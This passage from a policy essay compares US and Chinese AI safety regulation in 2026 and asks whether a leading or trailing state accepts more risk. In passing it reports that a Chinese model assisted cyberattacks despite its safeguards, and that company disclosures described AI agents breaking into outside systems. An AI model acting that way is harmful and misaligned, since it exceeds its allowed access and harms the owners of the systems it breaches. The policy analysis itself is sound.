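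The United States has no equivalent federal licence. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework that opposed any new federal body to regulate AI and asked lawmakers to override state laws that hindered American dominance (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before release.

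The companies have since promised more. On 29 September, several signed voluntary commitments with Trump. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

| | United States | China |
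|---|---|---|
| Government review before release | Voluntary | Compulsory for many public services |
| Main concern of the review | Dangerous abilities, such as cyberattacks | Mostly harmful or forbidden content |
| Plan for catastrophic risks | No federal requirement, but a 2025 California law requires large developers to publish one | Not required by the 2023 rules |
| Models used only inside a company | The California law requires developers to report on catastrophic risks | Exempt from the 2023 rules |

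China sets stricter requirements than the United States for what companies must do before releasing an AI system, but its rules do less to prevent disasters that would hit both countries. The rules show that the government is willing to slow its companies down even while they are behind. That doesn't mean it would do so to prevent an AI system from escaping control, because the political speech the rules forbid is a danger to the government itself and not to its rival.

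### Two arguments about who will take more risk

One argument is that China will accept more danger because it is behind and fears American domination. Changes to its AI rules offer some support for this. The first draft, in April 2023, would have made companies guarantee that their training data was truthful and accurate. The final version asked them only to take effective measures to improve the data's quality, and it exempted research. ChatGPT had recently shown how far behind Chinese companies were, and officials said they wanted to encourage development as well as security.

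Chinese models also provide some support for the view that a trailing state would cut safety more. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with cyberattacks in the July tests and that its safeguards did not stop it. But those safeguards were the responsibility of a company, Moonshot, rather than the state. Moonshot reduced its next model's hacking ability before release, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's frank account of this unusual for a model launch.

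A weakness of this argument is that dropping precautions would gain China little. Suppose safety tests delay each Chinese model by a month and China is seven months behind. Scrapping the tests would still leave it about six months behind. Extra chips would help far more. Cutting safety becomes attractive if the gap shrinks to a few weeks or if the precautions hold China back much more, for example by ruling out a whole method of training.

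The opposite argument is that the leader has used its lead as a reason for lighter rules. When Trump postponed an earlier version of the June order in May, Ferguson quotes him as saying "we're leading China" and reports that he did not want to get in the way of that. A political action committee backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has also argued that AI rules would let China gain superiority. Both want to protect the lead by avoiding delay, and cutting safety can serve that aim, as going without helmets did for the hockey players.

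A 30-day review would use up only a small part of the United States' lead. Even if development stopped during the review, the delay would equal about a seventh of a seven-month lead, or a quarter of a four-month one. In practice the delay would be shorter, because a company can keep working on its next model while the government examines the last one. A leader with several months in hand can accept this delay and stay ahead, as it can in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The claim that China would overtake is more convincing as an objection to rules that would stop development for most of a year.

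However, American policy has not consistently followed the logic of a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the government has allowed sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which helps the laggard. It also finds no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and suggests that American companies may be exaggerating the threat to win favourable policies. Nor does a closer rival always lead to weaker precautions. The government asked for more precautions in the September commitments, when ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) and others were reporting that China was catching up. The companies' disclosures about agents that had broken into outside systems more likely prompted the request.

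### Joint guardrails in speech and in writing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

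US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published a narrower principle, agreed by Xi and President Biden, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

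None of these statements requires either country to test a model or delay its release, so they are weak evidence about how much risk each would take. They do suggest that neither government wants to be seen as the reckless one. A channel for reporting incidents could be more useful than a general promise, because a state that learns of a rival's accident has less reason to guess, and guessing can be expensive, as it was in the missile gap.

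### Separating position from other causes

The United States has led China for the whole period, so a simple comparison of the two cannot separate the effect of position from the effects of their other differences. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for instance, assume that democracies tend to care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy also takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. If that is right, the United States could cut safety because of China's form of government rather than the size of the gap.

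The European Union and South Korea are democracies well behind the United States in AI, and both have passed binding AI laws. This is only weak evidence against the idea that being behind makes a state careless, because a state with few leading AI companies has less to lose by regulating them. The best comparisons would be between democratic and non-democratic states that trail but have companies close enough to the frontier to catch up.

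Policy changes within one country can show the influence of domestic politics. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The United States was the leader both before and after the presidency changed hands. The revocation cannot have been a response to DeepSeek's R1, the model that convinced many Americans that China was catching up, because R1 was released the same day.

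Researchers studying threat perception need a case in which a state's apparent position changes while its real one does not. Artificial Analysis may have provided one when it revised its index in late October 2026. Qi notes that a Kimi model ranked fourth in the world under the old version, but under the new one no Chinese model ranks above twelfth. If American officials become more relaxed about safety reviews after such a change, or Chinese officials less patient with their own, they are reacting to the published ranking. Private intelligence estimates would be better evidence of what officials believe, but governments usually release them only decades later.

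Another test would compare technologies within China, which trails in AI models but leads in consumer drones. If a country's position in the race matters, Chinese regulators should be more willing to delay a new drone than a new AI model when the possible harm is similar. If they are equally strict with both, China's form of government or domestic politics more likely explains how strict they are.
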